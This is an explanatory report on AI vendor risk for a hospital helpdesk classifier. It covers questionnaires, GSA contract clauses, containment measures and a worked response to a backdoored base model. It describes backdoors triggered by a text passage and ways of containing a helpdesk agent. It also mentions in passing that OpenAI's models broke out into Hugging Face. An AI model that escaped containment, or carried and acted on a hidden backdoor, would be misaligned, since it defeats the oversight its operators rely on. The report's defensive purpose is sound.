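The March 2026 report by Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre divides the AI supply chain into five layers and describes 11 "grey zones" where responsibility is unclear, including pre-trained models, outsourced data labelling and AI tools that staff use without permission. It recommends putting security requirements in contracts and testing purchased models, but does not include a questionnaire. It also warns that assurance is hard to obtain because there are few agreed measures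 or standards.

The hospital could start with the ten Australian questions, check the grey zones for dependencies it missed, and use the health sector's longer list only for products rated high or critical.

### What buyers do, and whether questionnaires work

There is little evidence about how organisations choose AI vendors. In a survey by Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, five of 18 respondents (28%) said their organisation had changed vendors because of problems with trust or compliance. The respondents came from 13 organisations, including Microsoft, Cisco, BAE Systems and the Oxford centre itself, so many were suppliers or security specialists rather than typical buyers. Even if the 18 had been a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 53%. The Laboratory for AI Security Research, a British public-private partnership, supported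 the work.

In an older and larger survey, from 2020, RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute asked 154 people who manage supplier risk about vendors of all kinds. Although 84% used questionnaires, only 14% were highly confident that the answers reflected what vendors did. RiskRecon sells security ratings, which compete with questionnaires.

On the suppliers' side, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations for a 2020 paper, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Better tools have appeared since, but nobody seems to have repeated the interviews.

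These surveys don't show whether a vendor with good answers is less likely to have an incident. Two studies of ordinary security give more relevant evidence. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their insurance claims. Companies that reported using automated methods to lock down their systems' settings were almost six times less likely to have had an incident. In 2015 Yang Liu and colleagues predicted about 90% of breaches, with a false-alarm rate of 10%, from signs visible from outside a company, such as misconfigured servers.

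Answers to specific security questions can therefore be informative, at least when the respondent has a reason to be accurate. An insurance client can lose its cover for a false answer, whereas a vendor seeking a sale has a reason to sound reassuring. Neither study covered AI components. The Health Sector Coordinating Council warns buyers not to rely only on standard questionnaires and certificates, but it gives no data on how often they fail.

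A vendor also can't disclose in a questionnaire what it doesn't know. SolarWinds could have answered every question honestly in the spring of 2020 and still shipped the attackers' code. The hospital learns most from questions that require a document it can check, and from answers in which the vendor admits gaps.

### Contract terms on disclosure and changes

A vendor's answers on a form may not be binding, so the hospital should put the important ones in the contract. Virginia's state government uses the answers to its Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Vendor Assessment Plan* to decide what its contracts should require.

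The most detailed public example of such terms comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for US federal agencies. Its March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, would have given contractors 30 days after winning a contract to disclose every AI system they used. A revised draft followed in June, and the final clause took effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The hospital should ask for a list of AI systems before it signs, because one that arrives afterwards can't affect its choice.

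The June draft covered changes in more detail. It would require contractors to give 30 days' notice before replacing a language model or adding a supplier (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). They would also have to tell the government within seven days of finding that a change had made a model more biased, less safe or less accurate.

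Notice of a model change doesn't tell a buyer whether the new model is any good. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends copying the structure of the final GSA clause, which combines notice with access to the new model and tests run by the buyer. The March draft suggested at least 30 days of access for a major version and 15 for a minor one before the old model became unavailable. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's sample clause goes further by letting the customer delay or reject an update.

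Long notice periods are a bad idea for urgent repairs. If a vendor had to wait 30 days before releasing a filter for a known backdoor, attackers would have a month to use the backdoor. The health sector guide is unclear about timing, suggesting 72 hours' notice before a security patch in one place and emergency patches within 72 hours in another. The hospital should choose the second version, which sets a deadline for the vendor instead of making the customer wait, and accept emergency fixes immediately, provided it can undo them.

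### Testing, audits and exit

Both GSA drafts would let the government test a model with its own questions and keep those questions secret, so a contractor couldn't tune the model to pass. The hospital can do this without a special clause, because the product runs on its server. A customer of a hosted service should check that the terms of use allow such tests.

The council's sample contract also gives the customer a right to audit the vendor with 30 days' notice. However, Loeb & Loeb's *60 Seconds on Tech Sourcing* (2026) notes that audit rights often don't extend to the company that made the underlying model, and suggests asking the vendor to pass on that company's reports and attestations.

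A model from a hub may come with no one to audit and no contract with its maker. The June draft of the GSA clause would have passed duties down the supply chain to model developers, or let the contractor collect attestations from them. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called the duties unworkable for developers who publish their weights. The objection is reasonable, since someone who gives a model away doesn't know who is using it. Will (2026) reported in August that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

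The hospital's contract should therefore make monitoring the responsibility of the vendor, which can check the base model's page every day and pass on any warning. The council suggests that vendors report critical incidents within two hours and others within 24, but those deadlines help little if the vendor isn't looking for problems.

Exit terms often get less attention than they deserve, according to *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* (2026). The council suggests 12 to 18 months' notice before a product's end of life, the return of data within 30 days in a format other products can read, and up to 40 hours of help with the move. The hospital should make sure the returned data includes its staff's corrections to the classifier's labels, which it could use to test a replacement.

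### What a small buyer can obtain

A hospital that pays for one of 400 licences can't dictate terms as a government can. Even GSA had to compromise. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which represents vendors, asked it to leave out AI merely embedded in commercial tools, and the June draft exempted language models in common commercial products. It also let contractors keep weights and trade secrets private. The draft covered only models that generate text, so it probably would not have applied to a classifier that picks a label.

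Small buyers don't have to write their own clauses. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* lists templates from the EU, the Australian government and others. It also warns that unrealistic demands can prolong a negotiation or make it fail, and that even a strict contract can't remove all the risk.

The hospital should begin with requests that take the vendor little work: the base model's name, the hashes, an email when either changes, and a way to switch the feature off. A vendor that keeps proper records can supply these in an afternoon, so a refusal would be a warning sign. Several hospitals can also send the same questions together, which saves the vendor work and gives it more reason to reply. If the vendor still refuses, the hospital can buy another product or use this one only where mistakes do little harm.

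### Containing the classifier

Most containment measures don't need the vendor's agreement, and they work even if its answers were wrong.

| Measure | What it limits | What it does little about |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege, meaning only the permissions the feature needs | Damage by malicious code | Wrong labels |
| Network limits | Theft of data and unannounced downloads | Wrong labels and damage on the server itself |
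| Isolation on a separate virtual machine | Spread of malicious code to other systems | Misuse of data the feature may read |
| Staged updates | Accidental faults and bad training data that affect ordinary tickets | Backdoors whose trigger doesn't appear during the trial |
| Output checks | Wrong labels, whether planted or accidental | Malicious code |
| Off switch | Further harm once someone notices a problem | Harm already done |

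The classifier's account needs permission to read new tickets and write two labels, but not to delete tickets, open patient records or log in to other servers. The hospital should check these permissions after every update, because the Health Sector Coordinating Council warns that updates can reset security settings to their defaults.

A firewall can block all of the server's outgoing traffic except downloads from the vendor's update address, so the product still receives updates and the list of withdrawn models. The firewall's log may also show something the vendor didn't disclose, such as an attempt to send tickets to another company's AI service.

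To stage an update, the hospital runs the new classifier alongside the old one and compares their labels without acting on the new ones. It receives 200 tickets each working day, so a two-week trial covers 2,000. If the two versions disagree on 30 tickets, one person can read those in ten minutes.

Rereading a random sample of tickets is a weak way to catch a single one that the classifier has wrongly marked as routine. If the classifier marks 150 tickets a day as routine and staff check 20 of them, they have a 13% chance of seeing that ticket. A simple rule that sends any ticket containing words such as "ransomware" or "phishing" to a person is more likely to catch it, but will miss tickets that are worded unusually.

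A time limit protects against both. If staff open every ticket within four hours, whatever its label, a wrong label can delay a ticket by at most four hours. This takes no extra reading, because they have to open every ticket eventually.

The council's sample contract requires the vendor to cover claims over training data it had no right to use, a legal problem that containment can't solve.

### Containing an agent

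If the vendor instead offers an assistant that reads tickets, resets passwords and restarts servers, a backdoor could give an attacker a working account, while a backdoor in the classifier can only make it choose the wrong label. Anyone who can email the helpdesk can send the assistant a trigger, and in Boisvert and colleagues' experiments a passage of text was enough to activate a backdoor.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends treating a vendor's AI agent as a new kind of insider. The agent should have its own identity and closely managed credentials, and staff should record its normal behaviour so they can spot departures from it. A report by Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre also warns about connections with excessive permissions, which an attacker can abuse without touching the model.

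Staff can correct the classifier's labels after the fact, but an agent's commands take effect immediately, so they have to be checked first. Ordinary software outside the model should enforce these checks, because a compromised model may not follow its instructions. The hospital could let the assistant reset ordinary staff passwords but require a person to approve anything involving an administrator's account. If the assistant asked for approval hundreds of times a day, people would soon stop reading the requests.

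Limiting the number of actions also helps, but the hospital would need an automatic alarm as well. Even with a limit of 20 password resets an hour, an assistant that went wrong at midnight could reset 160 passwords by eight in the morning.

Isolating an agent is harder too, because it can look for a way out, as OpenAI's models did before they broke into Hugging Face. The hospital should assume that the assistant could escape through any service it can contact, and should keep the assistant's logs on a machine the assistant can't alter.

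The council describes a gradual shutdown that first limits how often the system can act, then restricts its inputs and outputs, then removes some of its abilities, and finally turns it off. Switching off an agent also means cancelling its credentials and stopping any commands already running. For each stage, the hospital needs a plan for doing the work without the agent and someone on every shift with the authority to act.

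### One hospital's response to the backdoor

Before buying the helpdesk product, the hospital read the vendor's component record. It noticed that the fine-tuning messages came mostly from buyers of consumer electronics, so it ran the classifier on 100 of its own past urgent tickets, and the classifier marked 12 as routine. The hospital bought the product to assign tickets to teams and accepted the urgency label only with the four-hour limit.

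The vendor's notice about harbour-small 1.1 arrives on Monday 1 March 2027. The administrator confirms that the installed file's hash is on the list of affected files and switches off the urgency label. Staff then sort all 200 daily tickets by hand, which takes just over an hour at 20 seconds each. They also search old tickets for the trigger phrase. Because of the time limit, someone opened each of these tickets within four hours, so staff only need to check whether the delay did any harm.

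The hospital installs the vendor's filter the next day but leaves the label off, since variations of the phrase might still work. When the replacement arrives on 12 March, the administrator asks for a new component record because the new classifier has a different base model, which the hospital has never assessed. The two-week trial then starts, and staff keep sorting tickets by hand until it ends on 26 March.

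The sorting takes about 22 hours over those 20 working days, which the hospital can manage. A customer with 5,000 tickets a day would need almost 28 hours of reading every day, so it should have another fallback ready, such as sorting by keyword, before it depends on the classifier.
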